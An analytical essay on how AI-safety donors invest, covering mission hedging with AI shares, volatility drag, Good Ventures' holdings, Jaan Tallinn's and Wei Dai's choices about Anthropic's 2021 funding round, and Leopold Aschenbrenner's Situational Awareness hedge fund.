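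Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was mostly making the first kind of bet when he wrote in 2024 that he kept about half of his share investments in AI companies. He thought the market was underpricing AI's long-term effects. If a foundation's trustees agree with him, they should record that as their reason for holding the shares, because a later fall in the ratio *k* wouldn't affect that reason but a rise in the share price would.

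### Whether the money would arrive in time

The ratio of 3 is the least certain number in the example. In 2022, Michael Dickens, a researcher who writes about investing for donors, gave an argument for a ratio above 1. He compared safety research to drawing ideas from an urn, any of which might solve the problem. If powerful AI is decades away, someone else will probably draw the crucial idea, so funding one more draw adds little. If it is only a few years away, there will be few other draws, so each one matters more.

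But research takes time, and a foundation can't hire and train a hundred safety researchers in six months, however much its shares have gained. Dickens noted that faster progress could make success so unlikely that extra money would do less good. In that case, the foundation should want more money when AI progress is slow. Hillebrandt noted the same possibility for climate change, where spending might become less useful once the damage could no longer be prevented.

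The formula can include this worry. Suppose a dollar is worth three times as much in the fast case if the foundation can spend it in time, and nothing if it can't. If half the fast cases leave enough time, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and the best allocation to AI falls from 92% to 37%. If only a third do, the ratio is 1 and the foundation should hold no extra AI shares. If the fraction is even smaller, the foundation should own less AI than an ordinary investor.

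Share prices help somewhat here because they reflect investors' expectations and can rise years before profits appear. Money may also become easier to spend quickly if AI systems can do much of the safety research, although computing power would probably be getting more expensive too. Neither helps if progress stays slow until shortly before AI becomes dangerous and then speeds up very suddenly.

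Each of the foundation's dollars could also do less good in the fast case, even though the problem has grown, because others may spend more. Governments and new donors may start paying for safety work once the danger is obvious, and AI developers may spend more on it themselves.

Share prices also don't always rise when the danger from AI does. One reader of Hillebrandt's essay imagined a scandal that embarrassed AI developers and gave an early sign of worse problems. The developers' shares might fall just as safety work became more urgent. Strict regulation could also lower share prices, but while reducing the danger, which would suit the foundation better.

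A foundation that takes these objections seriously can still hold a hedge, but it should plan how to spend the gains. It could sell some shares each time the price rises by half, for example, and give the money to organisations that have already shown they can grow. If it waited to sell until AI was obviously dangerous, it would have more money but little time to use it.

### Volatility drag and a better-diversified rival

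AI shares have another cost that average returns hide. Shares that rise 70% one year and fall 50% the next turn $100 into $170 and then into $85. Their average return was 10% a year, but the owner has lost $15, while $100 in a fund that earned a steady 10% would have grown to $121. This loss from large swings is called volatility drag. A good approximation is

compound return = average return − ½ × (volatility)²

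where volatility is the standard deviation of yearly returns. In this example it is 60%, so the compound return is about 10% − 18%, or a loss of 8% a year. The logarithmic formula already allows for this, which is why it recommends no AI shares when the ratio is 1.

Readers of Hillebrandt's essay built a spreadsheet to test his idea. The first version assumed that money would be ten times as valuable if powerful AI arrived soon, and it estimated the benefit of an all-AI portfolio at an extra 2% a year. After another reader corrected for volatility drag, the benefit became a loss of 1.1% a year, and the best portfolio held about 8% in AI shares. But if money were 100 times as valuable, the all-AI portfolio gained the equivalent of 24% a year even after the correction.

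In 2022, Dickens built a more detailed model of donors with part of their money in a legacy holding, such as a founder's shares in one company. He compared two uses for the next dollar they took out of that holding. They could buy a basket of AI shares, or they could invest in whichever portfolio gave the best return for its risk, enlarged with borrowed money. He tried two versions of that portfolio, one with shares and bonds from around the world and one built around cheap shares, recently rising shares and a fund that follows market trends.

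| Investment | Expected return a year | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy holding | 7% | 30% |
| Basket of AI shares | 7% | 25% |
| Global shares and bonds | 5% | 9% |
| Cheap and rising shares, with trend-following | 9% | 13% |

The global portfolio has a modest expected return unless the donor borrows. Dickens assumed that donors could accept a volatility of 30% and borrow at 2% interest. At that risk, he expected the global portfolio to return 12% a year and the other version 19%. The AI basket, raised to the same risk, would return only about 8%. To be worth holding, the basket has to make up the difference by paying off when money is most useful.

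How well AI shares work as a hedge depends on how much AI progress varies and how closely the shares follow it. Dickens used industry revenues, AI test scores and published forecasts to estimate that the volatility of AI progress was between 4% and 20% a year. He found that its correlation with share prices was weak (0 means no connection and 1 means moving in step). Chip companies' shares had a correlation of 0.17 with AI test scores, hardly higher than the S&P 500's 0.15. He doubted that any practical basket of shares could have a correlation above 0.5.

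The hedge was better than the leveraged global portfolio if AI progress had a volatility of 20% and the correlation was at least 0.25. At 10% volatility it needed a correlation of 0.5, and below that it was always worse. It was worse than the version with cheap and rising shares even on optimistic assumptions. It was also worse in an alternative model where money keeps growing until powerful AI arrives, because fast progress leaves the money less time to grow. Dickens thought there was a 70% chance that safety donors should not add to a hedge.

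But his conclusion depends on borrowing. To reach 30% volatility with the global portfolio, a donor needs more than three dollars of investments for each dollar they own. Dickens estimated that a well-diversified portfolio with that much risk would have lost about 85% in the Great Depression and 70% in 2008. Few trustees would accept the risk of such losses, and American foundations have to report to the tax authority each year whether they made investments that jeopardised their charitable purposes. Dickens thought that donors who can't borrow should probably hedge, so his model doesn't contradict the example above, in which the foundation couldn't borrow.

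Borrowing also became much more expensive soon after he wrote. If it costs 4% instead of 2%, the leveraged global portfolio's return drops from 12% to about 7%, which is no better than the AI basket's return at the same risk. The drop is smaller in practice because bonds pay more when interest rates are higher.

Better hedges may now exist. Dickens complained that the companies doing the best AI research, such as Google, earned most of their money from other businesses, but since November 2026 a foundation has been able to buy Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange. The price of those shares should depend more on how well AI does than Google's share price does, although it could also fall if a competitor overtakes Anthropic. A few weeks of trading is too little data to show whether the correlation is above 0.25.

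Someone who thinks AI shares are underpriced can reach a different answer from the same model. Even with pessimistic assumptions about the hedge, AI shares beat the leveraged global portfolio if they outperformed the stock market by one percentage point a year. To beat the version of that portfolio with cheap and rising shares, they needed to outperform the market by ten points a year. Dickens was unsure whether they would, since shares in fast-growing companies have tended to do worse than the market.

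### How much safety money already depends on AI shares

How much a foundation should hold in AI shares depends on what other safety donors own, because their money pays for the same work. Suppose safety donors have $10 billion in total. The foundation has $2 billion, and the others hold 60% of their $8 billion, or $4.8 billion, in AI shares. With the payoffs in the example and a ratio of 1.5, the best total in AI shares is about $3.7 billion. The others already hold more than that, so the foundation should buy none. With a ratio of 3, the best total is $9.2 billion, so the foundation should put its whole $2 billion into AI shares.

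Donors' holdings are only partly public. Todd wrote in 2024 that the wealth of many safety donors rose and fell with AI shares. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which makes large grants for AI safety. Todd believed at the time that Good Ventures still held shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta, and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic.

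Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, its tax return for the year to June 2023, lists assets of $5.86 billion, including $2.41 billion in company shares and $2.34 billion in "other" investments. These totals don't separate AI from other holdings. During the year the foundation sold $2 billion of publicly traded securities that had originally cost about $235 million. It looks like the foundation was turning a founder's shares into a wider portfolio, as Dickens wanted legacy holders to do.

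The foundation has grown since then. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which summarises the foundation's tax filings, lists total assets of $7.94 billion and expenses of $377 million for 2024. For every 10% of those assets held in AI shares, a 50% fall in the shares' price would cost the foundation about $400 million, slightly more than its expenses that year.

Moskovitz and Tuna's exposure to AI extends beyond Meta. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a secondary source, they moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If so, a substantial amount of charitable money now depends on one AI developer's share price. The stake may be a deliberate hedge, or they may simply have invested early and never sold.

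Todd warned that a crash in AI shares could hurt safety work in several ways at once. Donors might lose half their capital and cut their grants. People who had warned about AI could look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and safety laws would be harder to pass. Cancelled projects would then damage morale among those still working on the problem. He estimated from Nvidia's option prices that its shares had roughly a 15% chance of falling by more than half within a year, though another reading of option prices gave about 5%.

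A mission hedger would reply that a crash probably means slower AI progress, so the foundation needs less money. Todd partly agreed, and thought a 50% fall might add a couple of years to his estimate of the time until transformative AI. But he also thought prices could crash while AI kept improving, for example if AI companies' revenue failed to double in a year. Donors would then have less money while the danger grew as fast as before.

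His warning has become more pressing since 2024. AI shares fell sharply in July 2026, and the largest cloud companies now plan to invest so much that AI revenue has to be far higher than before to justify the spending. Safety organisations that depend on one or two donors whose wealth is in AI would be wise to keep larger reserves than they did when that wealth was mostly in other technology companies.

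Foundations can also protect their grants from a crash by keeping some money out of the hedge. In June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation held about $810 million in cash and government bonds, enough for more than two years of grants at its rate of giving at the time. With a reserve like that, a foundation wouldn't have to sell AI shares at the bottom of a crash to pay the grants it had promised, and it could wait to see whether AI progress had slowed along with the share price.

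## Investing or declining in Anthropic's first funding round

In 2021, a few people who feared advanced AI had to decide whether to help fund Anthropic, a new company that planned to build it. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, invested and has publicly defended the decision. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk and decision theory, says he turned down an invitation to invest because he didn't want to add to the danger.

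### The first $124 million

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A round, usually a start-up's first large sale of shares. Tallinn led the round. The other investors Anthropic named were Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit.

Dario and Daniela Amodei, who ran the new company, had been vice-presidents at OpenAI, and at least nine of their colleagues there joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). They planned to spend the money on research that needed a lot of computing power, to make large AI systems easier to understand and steer. Dario Amodei said he also wanted the research to make AI systems more capable. An investor therefore had to fund AI safety and capability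 growth together.

Published figures for Anthropic's valuation at the time differ. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* gives $461 million, from the data firm PitchBook. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* gives $623 million, and Wei Dai remembers $1 billion. Some valuations include the newly raised cash and others don't, but this can't fully explain the differences, because adding the $124 million raised to PitchBook's figure gives only $585 million.

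Tallinn invested again in 2022, in a round that Anthropic said was led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the crypto exchange FTX. CzechCrunch, citing Forbes, reports that Tallinn paid about $60 million across the two rounds and still owns roughly 1.15% of the company. But Mint's *Who is Jaan Tallinn?* says he has never disclosed his exact stake.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CzechCrunch valued Tallinn's stake at $15.6 billion at the offer price of $83. The shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Up 45.8% in a Week* (2026). At that price, the same stake would be worth about $22.7 billion.

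### Tallinn's defence

Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He explained his reasons in an online discussion with some of his critics.

He argues that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks venture capital firms would most likely have financed Anthropic from the start if he had refused, as they did several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI. He seems to have tried to check this at the time. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that he asked Dario Amodei to look for venture capital offers before they agreed the deal, because he wanted to take another investor's place without adding money that would speed up AI. The request supports his claim only if Amodei got such offers, but other worried investors could easily use the same test to check whether they are replaceable.

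Even if Tallinn did take a venture capital firm's place, that firm would probably have put its money into another technology start-up, perhaps another AI company. Todd described the same chain of displacement for jobs. Anthropic could therefore have received the same amount while AI companies as a whole received more.

Tallinn's second premise is that he gives more when he is richer, so a profitable investment eventually funds more grants. His third is that his grants are needed most if AI advances quickly, which makes his stake a mission hedge like the foundation's in the previous section. But his money went to the developer, so the investment could have increased the risk it was meant to hedge.

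The argument depends heavily on the first premise. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Suppose that a dollar of AI spending does as much harm as a dollar of safety work does good, as for the saver with listed shares, and that Tallinn gives away his whole $22.7 billion. If refusing to invest would have had a 1% chance of preventing Anthropic from existing, his investment caused an expected $9 billion of AI spending, and his donations would outweigh it. The two would be equal at a chance of about 2.5%, or about 10% if competitors would have used three quarters of that computing power anyway.

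Tallinn thinks there was almost no chance that declining to invest would have hindered Anthropic. He is certain that the founders could have set up the company and raised an equivalent sum just as easily without him, perhaps at a better valuation. One of his critics wished that people worried about AI had agreed not to help start another AI developer, but conceded that Anthropic could by then have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture capitalists instead.

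But the calculation leaves out how different investors might have changed Anthropic. Tallinn believes the founders didn't want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, investors like him gave them more freedom. With ordinary investors, Anthropic might have released products sooner or spent less on safety research. It might also have attracted fewer researchers who cared about safety, which would have made it a weaker competitor.

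### What he concedes

Tallinn admits that he doesn't know whether his investments do more good than harm. A critic asked whether the safety work Tallinn had supported at and around AI companies made up for the faster development and extra competition. Tallinn replied that not knowing whether an action does good or harm is a serious problem, and that it comes up repeatedly when his grant programme debates what to fund. He told the Wall Street Journal, in a remark quoted by CzechCrunch, that a company focused on safety was great to have but was also proliferation, meaning the further spread of a technology he fears.

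His record before Anthropic gives some reason for doubt. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. He told an Estonian newspaper that he invests in AI companies to be present and talk to people. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reported that by 2023 he thought he had failed.

He probably invested in 2021 more for influence than to fund donations. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that he didn't expect to profit from it, according to NDTV Profit. If so, he wasn't counting on it to fund large donations. The donation argument may still justify what he does with the shares now.

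He also concedes that the shares are hard to sell. For more than five years, he owned part of a private company whose shares had no public market, which he called a big constraint on his giving. He said his policy of investing in start-ups and redistributing the gains doesn't work very well if powerful AI arrives very soon. This weakens his third premise, because the faster AI moves, the less likely he is to have turned his shares into grants in time.

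Tallinn still can't sell his shares freely. Ámbito reports that Anthropic barred some shareholders with more than 0.5% of the company from selling for up to a year after the listing, and Forbes estimates that he owns more than 1%.

### Why Wei Dai declined

Wei Dai says Anthropic invited a number of people from the effective altruism and rationalist communities to invest in its first round, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, and rationalists are a related online community that has long been interested in AI risk. Dai didn't want to signal by investing that starting another AI developer was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough.

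Unlike most investors, he had read a private document by Dario Amodei, *The Big Blob of Compute*, which shaped his impression of Amodei's views on safety. When he was later asked whether he had evidence that he refused because of the risk rather than because he thought the shares were a bad investment, he pointed to a comment he wrote in 2023. He explained that he had kept quiet until then because it seemed bad manners to discuss views from a private document in public. The comment came two years after the round, so his account of his motives rests mostly on his own word. However, he had little to gain from inventing it, since it meant admitting that he had given up a fortune.

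He also didn't want to take part in something he thought increased the risk. Like other objections based on complicity, this reason doesn't depend on whether another investor would have taken his place.

His remaining reason was that he believed a stake would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic. The amounts involved make this easy to believe. If an investor's $1 million had grown to $380 million, a law that cut Anthropic's value by a tenth would cost him $38 million. He might still support the law, but he would have a strong incentive to find faults in it.

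Wei Dai considered a more favourable explanation for the invitations, that Anthropic wanted people worried about AI to hold it to account, but this didn't fit the terms as he remembers them. Investors like him would have put their money into a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools several people's money and holds the shares as a single owner. Dai would have had no vote, because the vehicle's manager, who wasn't known for worrying much about AI risk, would have voted on everyone's behalf.

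Anthropic told him this was common for technology start-ups. He believed that, but noted that some such vehicles use pass-through voting, which lets each investor decide how to vote their part of the shares. At PitchBook's valuation, $1 million would have bought about 0.2% of the company, so one investor's votes would have changed little. The lack of votes mattered to him mainly as a sign of what Anthropic wanted from its small investors.

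Tallinn led the round and had dealt with Dario Amodei directly, so he might have been able to influence Amodei even without a formal vote. On the terms Wei Dai describes, a small investor could expect a financial gain and a chance to speak, while Anthropic could point to another supporter who took AI risk seriously. The influence argument for investing is therefore much weaker for a small investor than for Tallinn.

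### What an early endorsement was worth

Wei Dai's account led to an argument about whether his refusal had achieved anything. One participant thought Dai could have invested and said publicly that he wasn't endorsing the company. The participant argued that Dai's money would have been trivial next to Anthropic's other funding, that the founders would have become just as rich, and that hardly any other investor would have cared whether he took part. The participant also thought Dai had already proved his sincerity, and cautioned him against a "purity spiral", in which members of a group compete to be the most uncompromising.

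Another participant disagreed, arguing that many people would happily fund Anthropic by then, but that early investors had made a much larger difference. In this participant's view, most of the early staff joined because people in AI safety seemed to approve of the company, so that approval accounted for a very large fraction of its value. Anthropic would have recruited even more easily, the participant argued, if a few more respected people had invested.

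The timing of the first hires supports this only in part. At least eleven people came from OpenAI, and most or all of them had joined before the company announced its investors, so the announcement can't have attracted those who had. Anthropic had around 40 staff by the second round, and outside approval might have swayed the other 30 or so. But the founding team included people who had written well-known safety research, and new staff may have trusted them whoever the investors were. Interviews with these later hires about why they joined would be the best evidence.

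Tallinn accepts that pointing to investors who shared the company's aims may have helped with early recruiting, though he isn't sure. He also guesses that venture capital firms would have paid more for the shares, which gives the critics some support. If he is right, the founders accepted a lower valuation to have investors like him, so they must have thought such investors brought a good reputation, more independence or both.

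Anthropic raised $580 million in its second funding round, about a year after the first, which suggests that it could find money easily. But Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, and both Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. The founders may have preferred backers from these circles, or they may have needed them, so the second round doesn't show that ordinary investors would have supplied the same money in 2021.

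The two sides also disagreed about whether an investor can remain a critic. The participant who thought early approval mattered said that people who criticize a start-up they have invested in are at least shut out of later rounds, and that companies generally expect them to stay quiet. He added that investors in Anthropic would face heavy social pressure to take its side. Even so, he thought at least one of them had plausibly been right to invest, because that person had worked to counteract these problems.

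Tallinn's experience suggests that an investor can keep some independence. Mint reports that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, published an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. A pause would have held back Anthropic along with its competitors. But Tallinn was already rich, had led the first round and had known Dario Amodei for years. A less prominent investor who depended on invitations to future deals would have more to lose by speaking out.

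One of Tallinn's critics suggested that investors publish their concerns about a company before they invest, so that engineers thinking of working there know what to watch for. The public could also compare those concerns with the investor's later statements. If an early investor's approval attracts staff, a warning published at the same time should undo some of the harm. Anthropic might have withdrawn its invitation to invest in response, but that would have shown how much it valued investors' silence.

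Small investors no longer need an invitation to buy into Anthropic, since anyone can buy its shares on the exchange and criticise the company the next day. Their approval also matters much less to a company with thousands of potential buyers for its shares.

### Judging the policy instead of the cheque

Tallinn said it was fair to criticise him "from the FDT perspective". FDT is functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers known for their warnings about AI, proposed in 2017. Under FDT, a person should choose as if her decision also settled what everyone who reasons the same way will decide, whereas under causal decision theory, the more familiar alternative, she should count only what her own act would cause.

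In the standard illustration, two identical robots are in separate rooms. Each can keep $1 or have $3 sent to the other. Under causal decision theory, each robot should keep the dollar, since its choice doesn't affect the other's. But because they run the same program, they will either both keep $1 or both receive $3, so under functional decision theory each should send the $3.

Investors in a start-up could face a similar situation. Suppose ten people who worry about AI each plan to invest $10 million in a new developer, and venture capital firms would replace up to $50 million of that money if any of the ten refused to invest.

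| How many refuse | Money withdrawn | Money replaced | Shortfall for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million | None |
| 5 | $50 million | $50 million | None |
| 8 | $80 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| 10 | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

No investor would change anything by refusing alone, but if all ten refuse, the company gets half as much money. An investor who considers the effect of all ten refusing, rather than just her own refusal, could therefore decide to refuse. However, if all ten refuse, AI safety charities also lose whatever the investors would have donated from their gains.

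Tallinn says he uses the term loosely. He means that people should think about policies and how they would work if similar people followed them. He observed that his policy resembled those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, and thought he and Wei Dai could plausibly count as similar decision-makers.

Wei Dai rejects this, although he proposed updateless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. He says that research on these theories leaves him very confused about how to apply them. His best guess is that different people's decisions have hardly any logical connection, because people differ in their attitudes to risk, their spending and donations, their ethics and their trust in others' intentions. He suspects that if someone worked out the mathematics for humans, the group whose decisions matched his own would contain little more than copies of himself in other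 possible universes.

If Wei Dai is right, an investor in the example belongs in the first row of the table, and functional and causal decision theory imply the same choice for her. Even if she and four others who reason as she does all decline, venture capital firms replace all the money. Her decision matters only if at least five others make the same one.

A participant in the discussion also objected that someone can influence other people's choices in this way only if those people are also choosing because of functional decision theory. An investor who invests for ordinary financial reasons will still invest even if a believer in the theory refuses. Another participant replied that a softer version of the theory, which allowed for partial similarity between people, should be able to capture what most people mean when they appeal to it.

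The policy argument does not depend on functional decision theory, however. Tallinn could have called the other invited investors and proposed that they all refuse, or that they all invest only if they could vote. A public refusal by Tallinn, who led the round, might also have made others reconsider. These are ordinary causal effects, and they were much larger for Tallinn than for Wei Dai. Tallinn discussed the question with Yudkowsky and Soares around the time he invested. He says that the signal of approval made him hesitate, but that when he imagines a world where he declined, it isn't obviously better.

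Wei Dai declined to invest mostly because of common-sense ethics and standard game theory. He wanted to avoid signalling approval, helping to raise AI risk, and becoming biased. None of these reasons depends on other people reasoning as he does.

### What refusing cost, and what the gains have paid for so far

Wei Dai missed out on a very large gain by declining to invest. The table shows what percentage of Anthropic $1 million would have bought in the first round at each reported valuation, and what that percentage would be worth at the company's market value of $1.62 trillion on 3 December 2026.

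| Valuation in 2021 | Percentage bought with $1 million | Value if the percentage had never shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| $461 million (PitchBook) | 0.22% | $3.5 billion |
| $623 million (CzechCrunch) | 0.16% | $2.6 billion |
| $1 billion (Wei Dai) | 0.10% | $1.6 billion |

Dilution would have shrunk the percentage a great deal, because existing owners hold a smaller part of a company each time it issues new shares. As a rough guide, Tallinn has 1.15% of the company for $60 million, or about 0.019% for each $1 million. At the December market value, that is worth about $310 million.

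Adjusting CzechCrunch's $15.6 billion for the rise in the share price gives a higher figure, about $380 million for each $1 million. The two results differ because the sources seem to count Anthropic's shares differently. For example, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* gives a valuation that includes employees' stock options.

Both figures are probably too low for the first round alone, since Tallinn bought some of his shares in 2022, presumably at a higher price. If half of his $60 million went into the first round, $1 million invested then could be worth up to about $760 million. An investor who declined therefore gave up several hundred million dollars, before tax, for each $1 million they would have invested.

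Nobody could have known in 2021 how well Anthropic would do, so it would be unfair to judge the refusal by that. Someone who thought Anthropic had a 1% chance of doing this well, and would otherwise fail, should have expected $1 million to become about $4 million. Refusing would then have cost a few million dollars of expected donations, which is a more reasonable amount to give up to avoid complicity and bias.

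Some AI researchers have suggested that people with good aims could keep up with a dangerous AI system by copying whatever it does to gain money and power. Wei Dai offered his refusal to invest in Anthropic as a counterexample, since he couldn't copy a profitable strategy that he considered unethical. He also thinks founders and early investors in AI developers have made the world more dangerous, and finds it unfair that they should own so much of the future as a result.

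Little of Tallinn's own windfall has reached AI safety so far. He does much of his giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, according to one of his critics. Tallinn said that about half of his philanthropy isn't included in those figures, so his total for 2024 may have been around $80 million.

The increase fits his premise that he gives more as he gets richer, but Anthropic probably wasn't the cause. He said his giving also depended on cryptocurrency prices and on how much of his wealth he could sell, and he hadn't been able to sell much of his stake. The $60 million he put into Anthropic was nearly four times the fund's recorded grants for 2022, so the investment may even have reduced what he could give in the early years.

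Giving could increase greatly from now on. $22.7 billion would last more than 280 years at $80 million a year, even if it earned nothing. An investment of $1 million in the first round, if now worth $380 million, could pay for nine years of the fund's grants at their 2024 level. If Tallinn gives on anything like that scale within the next few years, his second premise will look much stronger than it does now.

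The amount could change a great deal before he sells. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. At that price, his stake would have been worth about $13.9 billion. The stake gained nearly $9 billion over the next eight days, more than 200 times what the fund gave away in 2024.

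## Situational Awareness LP: a hedge fund founded by a former safety researcher

While Tallinn invested his own money in an AI developer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, set up a hedge fund to invest other people's money. The fund, Situational Awareness LP, bet that AI would improve much faster than stock prices implied. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026. In July it lost about two thirds of its value and sold most of its listed shares to a rival to pay its lenders. Its history bears on whether such a fund speeds up AI and whether its gains last long enough for anyone to donate them.

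### From OpenAI to a fund

Aschenbrenner came from the same circles as several of Anthropic's first investors. According to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025), he co-founded the effective altruism group at Columbia University, graduated at 19, and then worked at the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people.

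OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. He says he had only sent three outside researchers a document of ideas about safety and security, which he considered normal practice at the company. He believes the real reason was a memo in which he called OpenAI's protection against foreign spies badly inadequate. OpenAI denied this.

Two months later he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay. He argued that AI was on course to match and then far exceed human abilities within a few years, that the United States had to stay ahead of China and protect its AI companies from theft, and that hardly anyone outside San Francisco had noticed. He also thought the few who had could become very rich. On a podcast at the time, he guessed that the right investments might return a hundredfold if markets suddenly took the prospect of such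 AI seriously.

He announced the fund along with the essay. It took its first money on 1 November 2024, according to *situational awareness lp* (kiankyars, 2026), a review of the fund's website and official filings. The fund's main early backers were Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Reports of its starting capital range from just over $100 million to about $225 million.

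Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties and had never managed a fund. His director of research, Carl Shulman, was in his forties and had worked at Clarium Capital, Peter Thiel's hedge fund. Shulman was also a respected forecaster and researcher in AI safety, so the fund had two senior people from that field.

A spokesperson told Goldman that the investors included company founders, wealthy families' investment offices, institutions and endowments, and that Aschenbrenner had almost all his wealth in the fund. The trading firm Jane Street also invested, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA.

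### What the fund bought

The fund mostly bought shares in companies that supply AI developers. It expected shortages of electricity and computing capacity to slow AI, so it looked for companies that had them. Its filings show that by the start of 2026 its largest reported holding was Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells can power a data centre without waiting for a grid connection (Goldman, 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*). It also owned shares in CoreWeave and in several bitcoin-mining companies, whose sites already had large electricity supplies that AI data centres could use.

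Memory chips became its other big bet. Asianet Newsable's *AMD, BE, CRWV In Focus* (2026) lists SanDisk and Micron, at over $5 billion each, as the largest positions in the fund's filing for the end of June, which covered $20.24 billion in total. But these filings, called Form 13Fs, leave out short sales and most foreign holdings, and they include options on American shares, some of which pay off when the price falls. Aschenbrenner later wrote that the fund was betting against Micron at the start of July.

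Aschenbrenner had presented the fund as an investor in listed companies, but it also bought shares in Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026) quotes and summarises his letter to investors of 24 November 2026. The article is a repost from ZeroHedge, a finance blog that had mocked the fund for months. According to this summary, the fund bought the shares in early 2025, in a funding round that valued Anthropic at $60 billion, and they were worth 14.8 times as much at the price of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

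### Messinger's case against the fund

Chana Messinger, who has worked at effective altruism organisations, wrote in 2024 that the plan for the fund made her nervous. Aschenbrenner and his investors would make more money if AI advanced faster, which gave them a reason to want progress even at the expense of safety. She thought backers such as Patrick Collison cared more about economic and technological growth than about the dangers of AI, so they were unlikely to counter that incentive.

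Messinger's other main worry was that Aschenbrenner's essay and fund would encourage a race between the United States and China while the two might still have been able to cooperate. The essay argued for keeping an American lead, and the fund would profit from the spending needed to keep it. She acknowledged that Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead so that the United States would have time to be careful. But if the lead shrank, the country would, by his reasoning, have strong grounds to hurry.

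The later careers of two backers support her second point. By 2026 Friedman ran AI products at Meta, and Gross was helping to run the group that builds its computing infrastructure. These jobs don't make them accelerationist principals, but both men were working to advance AI capabilities while the fund earned them money.

Her argument about incentives needs a qualification. The fund makes money when AI advances faster than share prices imply, even if it doesn't advance as fast as possible. In the November letter, Aschenbrenner forecast that 2027 would bring three normal years' worth of AI progress, while he thought the market expected less than one. He concluded that the fund would still profit if regulation slowed progress to two years' worth, and that such regulation might even help it. He also put a 10% chance on a government shutdown of AI after a catastrophe, which he thought could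 cut share prices by 80%. By his own forecasts, he had a financial reason to accept moderate regulation and to oppose a ban.

A fund like this can still lose money, at least in the short run, when people take AI risk more seriously. In September, six investments linked to the fund fell by 5% to 8% after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an alarming essay about AI, according to Protos' *Leopold Aschenbrenner is back to losing money in AI stocks* (2026).

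### What Messinger and her readers said in its favour

Messinger also listed ways the fund could turn out well. AI safety depended on a few donors, so a new one would be valuable. The fund might give Aschenbrenner a better understanding of the industry and better connections in it, which could improve his advice to governments. He might also be right about China.

She gave him credit for refusing to sign a non-disclosure agreement when he left OpenAI, which meant losing his shares in the company. Valyu, a software vendor that publishes a newsletter on AI, values the shares at about $1 million and describes the contract as a promise not to criticise OpenAI. The refusal is evidence that he would give up a large sum to stay free to speak, though the fund later exposed him to temptations many times larger.

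There is little evidence so far that Aschenbrenner will become a new donor. One of Messinger's readers pointed out in 2024 that the benefits would be more convincing if Aschenbrenner had said they were part of his plan. Press reports have since covered the fund's returns in detail but have not mentioned any donations from it or any promise to give away the profits. However, he may give privately, and with almost all his wealth in the fund, he would have little cash to donate.

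The evidence for the second benefit is better. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, many investors panicked and sold AI shares. An adviser to the fund told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman had been following DeepSeek and bought instead. Another of Messinger's readers thought that having money at stake would improve the fund's forecasts, but warned that it could also lead the fund to leave its best findings out of what it published, or to play down technologies it had been unable to invest in.

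### Whether the fund moved money to the bottlenecks

Extra money speeds up AI most when it goes to whatever is in shortest supply. Suppose the industry has enough chips to fill 10 gigawatts of data centres but enough electricity for only 8. Buying more chips would add nothing, while another 0.8 gigawatts of electricity would increase working capacity by 10%. A fund that spots such shortages early and invests in relieving them could do more to speed up AI than its size suggests.

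Most of the fund's stock-exchange purchases were secondary investments, so they could help the companies only by raising their share prices. In the earlier example of a $5 billion data-centre company, each $1 million of purchases led the company to invest about $120,000 more a year for as long as the price stayed higher. At the end of June, the fund held about $3.1 billion of shares in Bloom Energy and Nebius, which rents out computing power for AI. If roughly the same rate applied, these holdings would have added about $370 million a year to the companies' investment, or half that amount in total if prices fell back within six months.

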